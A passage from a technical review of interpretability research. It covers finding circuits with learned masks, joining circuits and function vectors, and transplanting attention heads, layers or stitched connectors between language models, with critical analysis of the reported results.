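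**Learning the masks.** To find a circuit, the researchers froze the model and trained a mask over the individual numbers that its attention and MLP modules output. A 1 in the mask keeps a number as it is. A 0 replaces it with its average over examples of the same operation. Training minimised:

loss = difference from the full model's output + λ × number of units kept

The first term makes the circuit faithful and the second makes it small. Gradient-based training cannot switch an entry directly from 1 to 0, so each entry starts as σ(βs), where the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts s and gradually raises β. With s = 0.1 and β = 1, the entry is about 0.52, so the unit is about half on. With β = 200, the entry is almost exactly 1 if s = 0.1 and almost exactly 0 if s = −0.1.

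The choice of λ largely determines what counts as the circuit. For copy, a λ of 0.01 kept 2% of the units but gave a faithfulness of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. Reducing λ to 0.0001 kept 13% and raised faithfulness to 0.94, and reducing it further to 0.000001 kept 30% and raised faithfulness to 0.999. An engineer would therefore have to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller circuit.

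Mondorf and colleagues checked the method on small transformers compiled from programs, where they knew which neurons mattered. It recovered all of these neurons for copy, reverse and swap. The compiled echo model was right only 42% of the time, and the method found a circuit that matched its behaviour, including its errors. In the trained model, five searches for the prepend circuit with different random seeds gave the same mask. Using zeros instead of averages gave noticeably different circuits, as the tests by Miller and colleagues would suggest.

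### What each circuit can do alone

Each circuit reproduced its own operation well, with a faithfulness of at least 0.90. Some could also perform other operations. The repeat circuit scored 90% on copy and the echo circuit scored 83%, which makes sense because repeat and echo both involve copying the string. The copy circuit could not perform repeat or echo, although repeating a string only requires copying it twice.

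Cross-task scores can be misleading when two operations produce similar outputs. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on swap even though it was still copying. Swapping turns A B C D into D B C A, so a copy of the original already has half the letters in the right place. On the positions where the two answers differ, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.01.

Overlap between circuits was again a poor predictor of how well they performed one another's operations. Most pairs had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42, yet they were worse at one another's operations than some pairs with less overlap. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and was mostly contained in the others. This is consistent with the model using copying as a step in several operations, but does not establish it.

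### Joining two circuits

The researchers joined circuits by taking the union of their masks, which keeps a unit if either circuit keeps it. Here is a union for two invented circuits in a model with five units:

| Unit | Repeat mask | Reverse mask | Union | Value used in the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Computed from the current input |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Computed from the current input |
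| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Computed from the current input |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Average over repeat examples |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Computed from the current input |

In the union, unit 3 is no longer held at its average, as it was in the repeat circuit. If that average is 0.2 and the current input produces 0.9, later units now receive 0.9. Unit 4 stays fixed at the average from whichever circuit is listed first. Listing the reverse circuit first would set it to the average over reverse examples, so the order can change the result even though the combined mask is the same.

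Mondorf and colleagues tested several unions on the six single-string operations. Some gained an operation that neither circuit could do well alone:

| Circuits joined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Shift | 7% | 1% | 31% |
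| Reverse and echo | Swap | 1% | 8% | 27% |

In other cases, the union's accuracy fell between those of its parts. On copy, the repeat circuit scored 90% and the reverse circuit 0%, while their union scored 80%. On reverse, the reverse circuit scored 96% and the swap circuit 27%, while their union scored 45%. The union of the shift and echo circuits kept only about half of each circuit's accuracy on its own task (56% on shift and 46% on echo), but did better on copy than either circuit alone.

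Some unions destroyed an ability entirely or almost entirely. Adding the swap circuit to the repeat circuit cut accuracy on repeat from 86% to zero, and adding the reverse circuit to the echo circuit cut accuracy on echo from 93% to 6%. Keeping all the units of a working circuit is therefore not enough to preserve its function. The circuit worked when the units outside it were fixed at particular average values, and the union changes some of those values.

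The gains also differ from what composing the operations would produce. Repeating A B C D and then reversing the result gives D C B A D C B A, whereas echo gives A B C D D. Swapping and then reversing does not give a shift either. A union runs both sets of units on the same input and does not ensure that one circuit's output becomes the other's input. A builder could not have predicted from their names that the repeat and reverse circuits would together produce echo.

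Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the reverse circuit moves the repeat circuit's activations into a region where the model can perform echo. This explanation depends on the full model having already learned all ten operations, including echo, on which it scored 99.9%. Every union restores some of the units that the researchers had ablated, and restoring all of them would bring back the whole model with all its abilities. The new operations are therefore existing abilities that the single circuits had lost, which limits what the experiment can show about building new circuits.

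Comparing the unions with circuits enlarged by the same number of random units would show how much the choice of restored units matters. To show that joining circuits can create an ability, researchers would need an operation that the full model cannot perform. The tasks in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) would suit such a test in an ordinary language model. The paper makes nine composite tasks from eight simple ones, such as finding the opposite of a verb and putting it in the past tense. Researchers could find a circuit for each simple task and see whether joining them helps on composites that the model gets wrong.

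### A vocabulary of circuits

Joining circuits would be easier with a catalogue of parts to choose from. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a vocabulary of "modular circuits", each a small group of connected units with a description of its function. Their aim is to make explanation cheaper, since a description written once could apply wherever the same group appears. They set five criteria for a good vocabulary:

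- **Consistency:** the share of tasks on which a circuit receives the same description. (This is not the consistency that Li and Subramani measured.)
- **Locality:** whether the units in a circuit are close together in the model and behave similarly.
- **Reusability:** the share of tasks whose full circuit contains this one.
- **Composability:** how much information the output of one circuit gives about the output of the next.
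- **Globality:** whether the vocabulary is small enough to manage.

Their method, ModCirc, finds a circuit for each task and takes the parts that any two circuits share. A graph neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, divides these shared parts into smaller pieces. Another language model then describes each piece, based on the words that activate it most. The researchers applied ModCirc to an 8-billion-parameter medical model, using four tasks to find the vocabulary and four others to test it. They compared ModCirc's pieces with random pieces of the tasks' circuits and of the parts the circuits share.

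| Score on the four test tasks | Random pieces of circuits | Random pieces of shared parts | ModCirc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusability | 0.09–0.11 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Consistency | 0.26–0.37 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Composability | 0.70–1.00 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.70–1.00 |

ModCirc clearly did better only on reusability, and a typical piece still appeared in the circuits of only about a third of the tasks. The learned division seems to add little, because reusability was 0.34 without it on the one task where He and colleagues report the comparison.

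The composability score uses mutual information, which is high whenever one output helps to predict another, so it does not measure whether circuits can be joined to do something new. A circuit that merely passes on its input can score high even though it adds no further operation. On one task, every method scored a perfect 1.00, including the random baselines, so the score does not distinguish a good vocabulary from a poor one there. He and colleagues chose this measure because they had no correct intermediate outputs to compare with.

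They also built a vocabulary from four language tasks in GPT-2 Small, then checked whether it contained the known circuits for two other tasks. Its pieces included 23 of the 25 components they counted in the IOI circuit, and 7 of 8 in a circuit that forms acronyms from three-word phrases. This is encouraging evidence that the pieces recur across tasks, but the score does not penalise including components that don't belong. Some descriptions are also too vague to serve as a specification. For example, "Extracting contextual relevance" describes heads that copy a capital letter, but it would fit many other heads equally well.

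### Adding function vectors

Another way to combine operations is to leave all the circuits in place and add vectors that tell the model which ones to use. Language models can infer a task from examples in a prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", for instance, a model may continue with "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry information about which task the examples show. They extracted it as follows:

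1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average this effect over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept 10 of 448 heads.
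4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

The researchers then used prompts with no examples and added function vectors to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. On six tasks, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

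Adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that the vector triggers computation in the layers that follow. The vector does not itself contain the circuit that performs the task. Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in programming, which lets a program call a function without holding its code. The vector can be reused across prompts in the same model, but copying it into another model would not copy the circuit it triggers.

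If two vectors each trigger a different function, their sum might trigger both. Todd and colleagues found that this works "to some extent" on tasks made from simpler ones. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) uses vectors learned by training instead of averages from attention heads, and adds a vector for antonyms to one for translation into French. The sum performed competitively at giving the French antonym of an English word, but a vector trained on ten examples of the combined task did better.

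Adding two functions' vectors does not specify which function runs first. Doubling 3 and then adding one gives 7, but adding one and then doubling gives 8. The vectors for "double" and "add one" have the same sum in either order, so adding them at the same place in the model cannot produce both answers. Order matters less when combining "antonym" with "translate into French", because either order usually gives the same word. A general method would need to specify which function runs first and where its result goes.

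Researchers can also combine changes to a model's weights. The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on a task is often called a task vector, although *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses that name for vectors in the model's activations. If one weight change improves a score by 4 points and another improves it by 3, applying both should ideally improve it by 7. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) tested this in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that the combined effect of two changes often differs from the sum of their separate effects.

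The interference depended on the prompt. In one merged model, it was about six points on code prompts but absent on mathematics prompts. Putting the same code prompts in the instruction format used for fine-tuning reduced it from 6.9 points to 0.3, but it was 12.5 points in a chat format that the fine-tuning had not used. Standard coding tests that use the training format would therefore miss it. Zhu and colleagues registered eight predictions in advance about the direction of interference in new pairs of tasks, and all eight were correct, so the interference was not random. These results concern changes to whole models, so they are weak evidence about single circuits, but they show that a combination can appear to work in one format and fail in another.

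### When a model has the steps but not the combination

A model can have every step a task requires and still fail at it. Llama-3.1-8B failed this way on questions about months, as did GPT-2 Medium on the Colored Objects task until researchers redirected its inhibition heads.

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) created such a failure under controlled conditions. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 80,000 sentences, so they knew exactly which structures were in its training data. One version translated English into Japanese, and another converted English into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table."

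The researchers then moved these phrases to other parts of the sentence. In "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", the phrase modifies the indirect object, and in "The friend in the room broke a cup", it modifies the subject. The model's training data included the words, the phrases and the sentence parts, but not these combinations. The model scored over 99% on new sentences with familiar structures and much lower on the new structures.

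| Task | Part of the model used | Phrase on indirect object | Phrase on subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole model | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Translation | Subnetwork | 91.4% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Whole model | 55.3% | 0.1% |
| Logical formulas | Subnetwork | 91.2% | 12.4% |

The masks that produced the subnetworks removed some weights and left the rest unchanged. With phrases attached to indirect objects, removing part of the model almost doubled its accuracy on translation, so the removed part was apparently interfering with a solution the model already contained. In the string experiment, by contrast, restoring units brought back abilities that the full model already had. Results for phrases attached to subjects were weaker, and on translation they varied widely between training runs.

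Even the successful subnetworks relied on more than the rules of grammar. Kumon and Yanaka removed information about sentence structure from the activations and measured accuracy on phrases attached to indirect objects. In most cases, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the subnetwork depended on that information. But when they removed information about how words depend on one another, the translation subnetwork kept some of its accuracy. They conclude that it combines grammatical knowledge with solutions that do not follow the structure of the sentence, and that the model learns these other solutions early in training.

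The researchers trained the masks on one part of the set of new combinations and tested them on the rest, so the search relied on correct answers for the structure in question, which an engineer might not have. An engineer who used this method to combine known steps would need examples of the finished task before finding the circuit, and could also use those examples to train the model directly.

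## Can a component be moved from one model to another?

The experiments on combining circuits all took place within one model, where every component uses the same coordinates. A component copied into another model reads a residual stream produced by different weights. Whether it keeps its function depends on how the two models' residual streams are related.

### Converting a component's coordinates

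Suppose the receiver represents everything the donor does, but in rotated coordinates. If the donor's vector at some position is h, the receiver's is Qh, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. Q changes the directions of vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and its transpose, Qᵀ, reverses the change.

A donor component f reads h and adds f(h) to the stream. In the receiver it should add the same information in the receiver's coordinates, which is Q f(h). But the receiver supplies g = Qh instead of h, so the component first has to recover h by computing Qᵀg. The converted component is therefore:

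f′(g) = Q f(Qᵀg)

In an attention head, the output-value matrix W turns the vector at an attended position into what the head writes. Because this step is linear, the conversion reduces to:

W′ = Q W Qᵀ

The product of the query and key matrices converts in the same way, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. In an MLP block, the input matrix A becomes AQᵀ and the output matrix B becomes QB. The neurons between them then compute exactly what they did in the donor. *ARO* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on its input side and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on its output side.

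In a stream with only two coordinates, for example, the donor's first coordinate might record that a name is repeated and its second how strongly to avoid that name. The receiver has these coordinates in the opposite order, so Q swaps the axes. (Strictly, a swap is a reflection, but the algebra is the same.) The donor has a head that reads the "repeated" signal and adds it to the "avoid" signal. Its matrix W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), while QWQᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

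| Head | Input | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head in the donor | (3, 1) | (0, 3) | Adds 3 to "avoid" |
| Unconverted copy in the receiver | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | Adds 1 to "repeated" |
| Converted copy in the receiver | (1, 3) | (3, 0) | Adds 3 to "avoid" |

The unconverted copy works in reverse, reading the "avoid" signal and adding it to the "repeated" signal. This could cause errors in any later component that uses either signal.

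### What a rotation leaves out

The model normalises the stream before a component reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation does not change. It then multiplies the coordinate on each axis by a learned number called a gain. Ignoring the division, gains of 2 and 1 turn the donor's vector (3, 1) into (6, 1). If the receiver has the same gains but its axes are swapped, the corresponding vector (1, 3) becomes (2, 3) instead of (1, 6).

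*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) deals with this by rewriting the model so that its normalisation has no gains. For a single transplanted component, the correction can go into its input matrix. If G_d and G_r are diagonal matrices containing the donor's and the receiver's gains, A becomes:

A′ = A G_d Qᵀ G_r⁻¹

From right to left, this removes the receiver's gains, converts the coordinates and applies the donor's gains. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. That average depends on the choice of axes, so LayerNorm needs a further correction. Even with the right correction, normalisation divides by a number that depends on everything in the stream. If the receiver's stream contains more unrelated information than the donor's, the part the component needs will be smaller after normalisation.

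*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes how rotating the queries in an attention layer and applying the matching rotation to the keys leaves their products unchanged. Two models can therefore have different query and key matrices but attend in the same way, so copying a query matrix without its key matrix can break a head. Copying only one of the two matrices in an MLP block can also break the block, because the other model may have the same neurons in a different order.

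A component has to come after whatever supplies its inputs, as the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium showed, and before whatever uses its output. An engineer also has to know what the inputs are, and tracing them can be difficult.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced the inputs of a head that suppresses the repeated name in the IOI task. They replaced the output of the first MLP block with its output on a similar prompt with no repeated name. The head's attention to the repeated name fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in a 160-million-parameter model, and it also fell in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But when they changed only the direct path from the block to the head, the head's attention did not change. The information must therefore pass through other components, which would be left out if only the head and the MLP block were copied into another model.

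### Are separately trained models rotations of each other?

The algebra assumes that one rotation turns the donor's stream into the receiver's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's activations and used it to reconstruct those of the others. The score was explained variance, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

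Without conversion, the average score was below zero at every point tested after the first two layers. McCann then ran pairs of models on the same text and calculated the orthogonal matrix that brought their activations closest together. With this conversion, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted matrices were as far from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, as random rotations would be. Separately trained models therefore can't be expected to use the same coordinates, even when they share an architecture and training data.

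McCann concludes that such models compute the same function up to a rotation, but other results in the paper support a weaker claim. For example, in a toy model with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets, rotated activations scored between 0.976 and 0.990, while random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A high score can therefore come mostly from matching the overall spread of the activations, without matching the features a transplanted head would read.

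The features themselves matched less well. McCann measured whether each feature was active on the same tokens in two Pythia models. The average correlation was close to zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, where 1 is a perfect match.

McCann also compared the weights of pairs of toy models that behaved almost identically, searching for the best alignment between them while allowing for rotations, reordered heads and neurons, and rescaled neurons. After alignment, the largest mean squared difference for any weight matrix was still at least 0.264, against a target of 0.001 set in advance. The effects of ablating components in one model also correlated only moderately with the effects in the other (r = 0.52 to 0.69). Similar behaviour therefore did not mean that the models' parts were interchangeable.

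The experiment also differs from the algebra because the exact symmetry uses one Q for the whole model, while McCann fitted a separate rotation at each of seven points in the Pythia models. If the best rotation changes between layers, a component would need one matrix for reading and another for writing.

Simpler conversions are unlikely to be enough. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) tried to align separately trained BERT models by reordering the coordinates of the residual stream before averaging the weights. Every learned reordering gave a worse result than leaving the coordinates alone. McCann's measurements suggest a reason, since the best reordering was only about 7% closer to the fitted rotation than no change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) instead rotates the whole stream, reorders the neurons and matches the heads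 in each layer. But it aims to align whole models, so it does not show whether a single circuit would work after conversion.

### Copying a head into an earlier checkpoint

The easiest transplant is between two checkpoints from one training run, since the receiver would have become the donor with further training. Even so, the coordinates can drift between checkpoints. When McCann compared an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia-70m model, the autoencoder scored −0.86 across checkpoints without conversion and 0.73 after a fitted rotation converted the coordinates. That rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations between different models.

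Dahiya and Blondin copied heads between checkpoints without any conversion. They studied three Pythia models on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the correct answer is the name that appears only once in the prompt. Early in training, these models go through a phase in which they usually prefer the repeated name. At the worst checkpoint of the 160M model, the correct name had the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts. The model already contained heads that copied the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses that name was almost inactive. It gave 0.9% of its attention to the name's second mention, compared with 93.4% at the end of training.

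The researchers identified the suppressing head by ablating each head in the final model and choosing the one whose ablation most weakened the preference for the correct name. They then copied its query, key, value and output weights into the same position in the worst checkpoint and ran that checkpoint normally. They scored the result as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one.

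| Model | Early score | After transplant | Final score | Gap closed | Correct name preferred after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Copying eight randomly chosen heads instead closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap. This control copied eight times as many heads, so copying mature weights is not enough by itself. But the researchers left the 20 heads that most directly promoted the correct name out of the random selection, which might have weakened the control. They also report only one random group for each model.

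Another control tested whether the early head was already computing the right thing, but too weakly. In the 160M model, multiplying its output by 16 raised the score only from −0.75 to −0.54, so the transplant must have changed what the head computes. In the 410M model, the researchers also copied eight heads that promote the correct name, which closed 88.1% of the gap.

This is the clearest evidence of portability for a component with a known function. The receiver lacked suppression, gained much of it without further training, and did not gain it from unrelated heads. However, the donor and receiver were very closely related. The head went back into its own position, among earlier versions of the components it had trained with. In the 160M model, the receiver would have developed a similar head by itself within another 1,000 training steps, by which point the head's attention to the repeated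 name had reached 84.9%.

The score also does not show whether the altered model would produce the correct name, because it compares only that name with the repeated one. At the worst checkpoint of the 160M model, the correct name ranked about 29th among all possible next tokens and the repeated name about 15th. Converting the head with a fitted rotation before copying it would show how much of the remaining gap comes from coordinate drift.

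Some studies move activations between models instead of weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. Replacing the outputs of three heads in one model with those of the same heads in another restored 59–119% of the original heads' effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped the attention patterns in a band of middle layers between two checkpoints, which carried over 61–73% of the difference in their behaviour. These experiments show that a receiving model can use a donor's signals, but they do not test whether the donor's weights can compute those signals from the receiver's residual stream, which a reusable component would have to do.

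### Copying weights between related models

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights probably have similar coordinates, since fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than training it from scratch. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Learning*) copied weights between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version, and between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, which they describe as an update of Phi-3 with additional training.

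Yoon and colleagues copied individual linear layers, which are single weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. They ran both models on the same inputs and measured the average size of each matrix's output. They then took the K matrices whose average output size differed most between the models and copied them from the better model into the weaker one. This ranking does not identify a circuit, because a matrix can produce very different outputs in the two models without causing the difference in accuracy, and average size does not measure the output's direction.

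They report that one transplant doubled accuracy and achieved 300% recovery, where recovery is the share of the gap between receiver and donor that the transplant closes. The test consisted of only 50 mathematics questions, so the percentages correspond to small numbers of answers:

| Models | Token limit | Receiver before | Donor | Receiver after | Matrices copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
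| Phi | 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Phi | 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 64 |
| Phi | 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Phi | 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemma | 32 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 128 |
| Gemma | 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemma | 128 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 64 |
| Gemma | 256 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 64 |
| Gemma | 512 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 64 |

The 300% comes from the first row. The transplant added three correct answers, and the donor had only one more correct answer than the receiver, so recovery is 3 divided by 1. If the donor had answered one more question correctly, recovery would have been 150%. Yoon and colleagues interpret the result as a "synergistic improvement" between the transplanted matrices and the rest of the receiver, but three answers are too few to support this.

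The choice of K further weakens the result. The researchers tried 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 matrices and reported whichever value gave the highest accuracy on the same 50 questions, which clearly favours the transplant. If the transplants had no effect, and each of the five altered models independently had a 6% chance of answering any question correctly, the best of the five would get at least six answers right about a third of the time. The altered models share many weights, so their results are not independent and the true figure may be lower.

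They also report no control with randomly chosen matrices, so the experiment does not show that the ranking identified useful ones. Some transplants were also not very local. Copying 64 matrices into Phi-3-mini replaces half of its 128 matrices of this type, four in each of 32 layers.

A transplant could also raise the score by making answers shorter. The prompt asked the models to solve each problem step by step and give the final answer in a box, but a limit of 32 tokens leaves little room for this. Similarly, some of the gains in Gemma could come from following the required format more often. Yoon and colleagues note that instruction tuning changes the format and length of responses.

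In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the choice of weights matters. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set contained a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained for reasoning. They measured how similar the activations at different points were to one another within the base model and within the reasoning model. They then found the neighbouring layers whose relationship to the rest of the model had changed most between the two. They copied these layers, which made up 15–35% of each model, from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one without further training.

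Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on 87 mathematics problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of harder competition problems. The researchers had used the 87 problems to choose the layers, so they also tested the models on 413 others from the same benchmark. On those, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by 1.0 point in the sixth.

Copying the same number of layers from elsewhere in the reasoning model lowered accuracy on average. The chosen layers did better than the average of the other positions in all 18 comparisons, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only eight of them. Receivers given the chosen layers also still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for those given layers that did not overlap the chosen ones.

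The transplanted layers made the answers longer on average, so some of the gain might come from longer reasoning. To test this, the researchers forced five of the original receivers to continue when they would have stopped. Forcing them to continue did better than the transplant in two models on the 87 problems, but not consistently across models and benchmarks.

A similar experiment with a medical model shows why a search in the donor can miss useful parts. Copying six layers from the medical model into its instruction-tuned parent raised the parent's accuracy on medical questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Replacing those layers in the medical model with the parent's versions changed its accuracy from 73.0% to 73.8%, which was not a significant difference. The six layers therefore carried an ability that the medical model could keep without them.

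Lee and colleagues' results are reasonable evidence that groups of layers can be moved between closely related models. They are weaker evidence that circuits can be moved, because each transplant moved several whole layers, including everything else those layers do. The receiving models could already solve many of the problems, so the transplants improved an existing ability.

### Copying blocks between separately trained models

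Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, moved blocks between models with no shared training. Parra trained 25 models the size of GPT-2 Small, all with the same tokenizer, five on each of five kinds of text: English children's stories, Python, C, assembly and machine code. Parra then copied parts of a model trained on stories into four others, one trained on each of the other kinds of text.

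The experiment measured how well the models' activations predicted brain recordings, not what the models could do. Parra fitted a linear model from the activations to recordings of people reading English sentences in a scanner, and scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity.

For each receiver, Parra replaced either the embeddings or one of the 12 blocks, then measured the score at every later point in the model. This gave 360 results across the four receivers, 48 from replacing the embeddings and 312 from replacing a block. Only two results differed significantly from the unaltered model. Both were in the machine-code model, where one score was higher and the other lower.

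Parra warns against concluding from a failed transplant that single blocks carry nothing useful, because without a trained connecting layer, researchers cannot tell whether the representations were incompatible or the information was missing. A block moved into another model receives unfamiliar coordinates and normalisation statistics, so it might fail even if it contains the right computation.

Another experiment in the paper supports this warning. Parra replaced all 12 blocks of each receiver with the donor's but kept the receiver's embeddings. Measured after the tenth block, the scores for Python, C and machine code stayed near 0.07 and the score for assembly fell to −0.01, compared with 0.114 for the donor. The blocks had trained together and had compatible coordinates, but they could not reproduce the donor's score from another model's embeddings because they had learned to use inputs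 in a different form. When Parra also copied the donor's embeddings, every receiver reached the donor's level after four blocks.

The brain score is also an insensitive test. Averaged over all blocks, the models trained on code scored 0.069, barely more than the 0.064 of untrained networks, so there was little gain from training for a block copied from another model to remove. A copied block might ruin a model's ability to predict code without changing this score. The experiment therefore gives little evidence for or against portability, beyond showing that copying blocks without suitable inputs does not work reliably.

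None of these studies copied an identified circuit between independently trained language models. A limited search found no experiment that did so and tested whether the circuit kept its function, though one may exist. The evidence for portability therefore becomes weaker as the models become less related:

| Donor and receiver | What moved | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one model | One head with a known function | Closed 35–68% of the gap, far more than random heads |
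| Models with the same pretrained weights | Several whole layers | Small average gains, better than layers from other positions |
| Separately trained models | Single blocks | Almost no change, on a measure unsuited to testing function |

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could use two of the Pythia-70m models, one as the donor and one as the receiver, and ablate the receiver's induction heads until it can no longer continue repeated sequences of random tokens. They would then fit Q on ordinary text, convert the donor's previous-token and induction heads, and add them to the receiver. The outputs of attention heads are summed, so the new heads would not have to replace existing ones.

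As controls, researchers would need to insert the same heads without conversion, the same heads with a random rotation, and unrelated donor heads converted with Q. If only the correctly converted circuit restored the ability, the main obstacle to moving it would be the difference between the two models' coordinates. If that circuit failed too, the models might represent the relevant features differently, or the heads might depend on other components left in the donor model.

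## Can trained connecting layers join parts of different models?

A rotation can convert a component between two residual streams only if they have the same number of dimensions and arrange their features in the same way. Stitching trains a more flexible connection instead. A stitched model runs the first layers of one model, passes their output through a small trained layer (the connector), and then runs the later layers of another model. The weights of both original models usually stay frozen while the connector is trained.

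Stitching began as a way to compare representations. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another to see whether the two represented images in equivalent ways. Later researchers also used it to build working models.

### Affine connections

One of the simplest connectors is an affine map, which multiplies the first model's vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

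T(h) = Ph + b

GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 Medium's has 1,024, so a map from Small to Medium needs a matrix P with 1,024 rows and 768 columns. Training changes only P and b, which together contain about 787,000 numbers. Unlike a rotation, the map can stretch, mix or discard directions.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They ran both models on the same text. For a token with activation x in the smaller model and y in the larger one, they minimised:

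loss = |T(x) − y|² + |T′(y) − x|² + α × round-trip errors

Here T converts activations to the larger model's coordinates and T′ converts them back. The last term penalises any change in a vector after it is mapped to the other model and back. Training never uses the models' next-token predictions, so the maps learn only to reproduce activations.

The researchers then ran each stitched model on web text and measured its prediction loss, where lower is better.

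| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models clearly work, but all six performed worse than both of the models they came from. The best one, which joined GPT-2 Small to the later layers of GPT-2 Medium, did nearly as well as GPT-2 Small alone, so the larger model's layers brought no benefit.

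In another test, the researchers converted the smaller model's activations to the larger model's coordinates and back, then ran the smaller model's remaining layers on the result. The loss rose by less than 1% in all three pairs. The maps therefore preserve almost all the information the smaller model uses, even though the larger model's layers cannot make full use of that information. However, the training directly rewarded accurate round trips, so this result is weak evidence that the two models represent the same features.

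### Joining a transformer to a recurrent network

Kotama and colleagues joined Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, and RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network. A recurrent network summarises earlier text in a state of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token. The researchers chose a pair that would be easy to join. Both models have 32 blocks, streams of 4,096 dimensions and the same tokenizer, and their base models were both trained on the Pile.

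The connector converts activations through a shared latent space, a common set of coordinates for both models. Each model has an encoder, which maps its activations into this space, and a decoder, which maps them back out. To go from Pythia to RWKV, the connector applies Pythia's encoder and then RWKV's decoder. Its training had two aims:

- each decoder should recover its own model's activations
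- the two encoders should produce the same vector for the same token.

The connector can turn one model's activations into the other's only because the encoders agree, since the researchers never trained it directly to do so. The same connector works for every layer and in both directions, so they could build eight stitched models without retraining it. It has 268.5 million parameters, 1.9% as many as the two models together, and they trained it on 2,075 short passages from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses.

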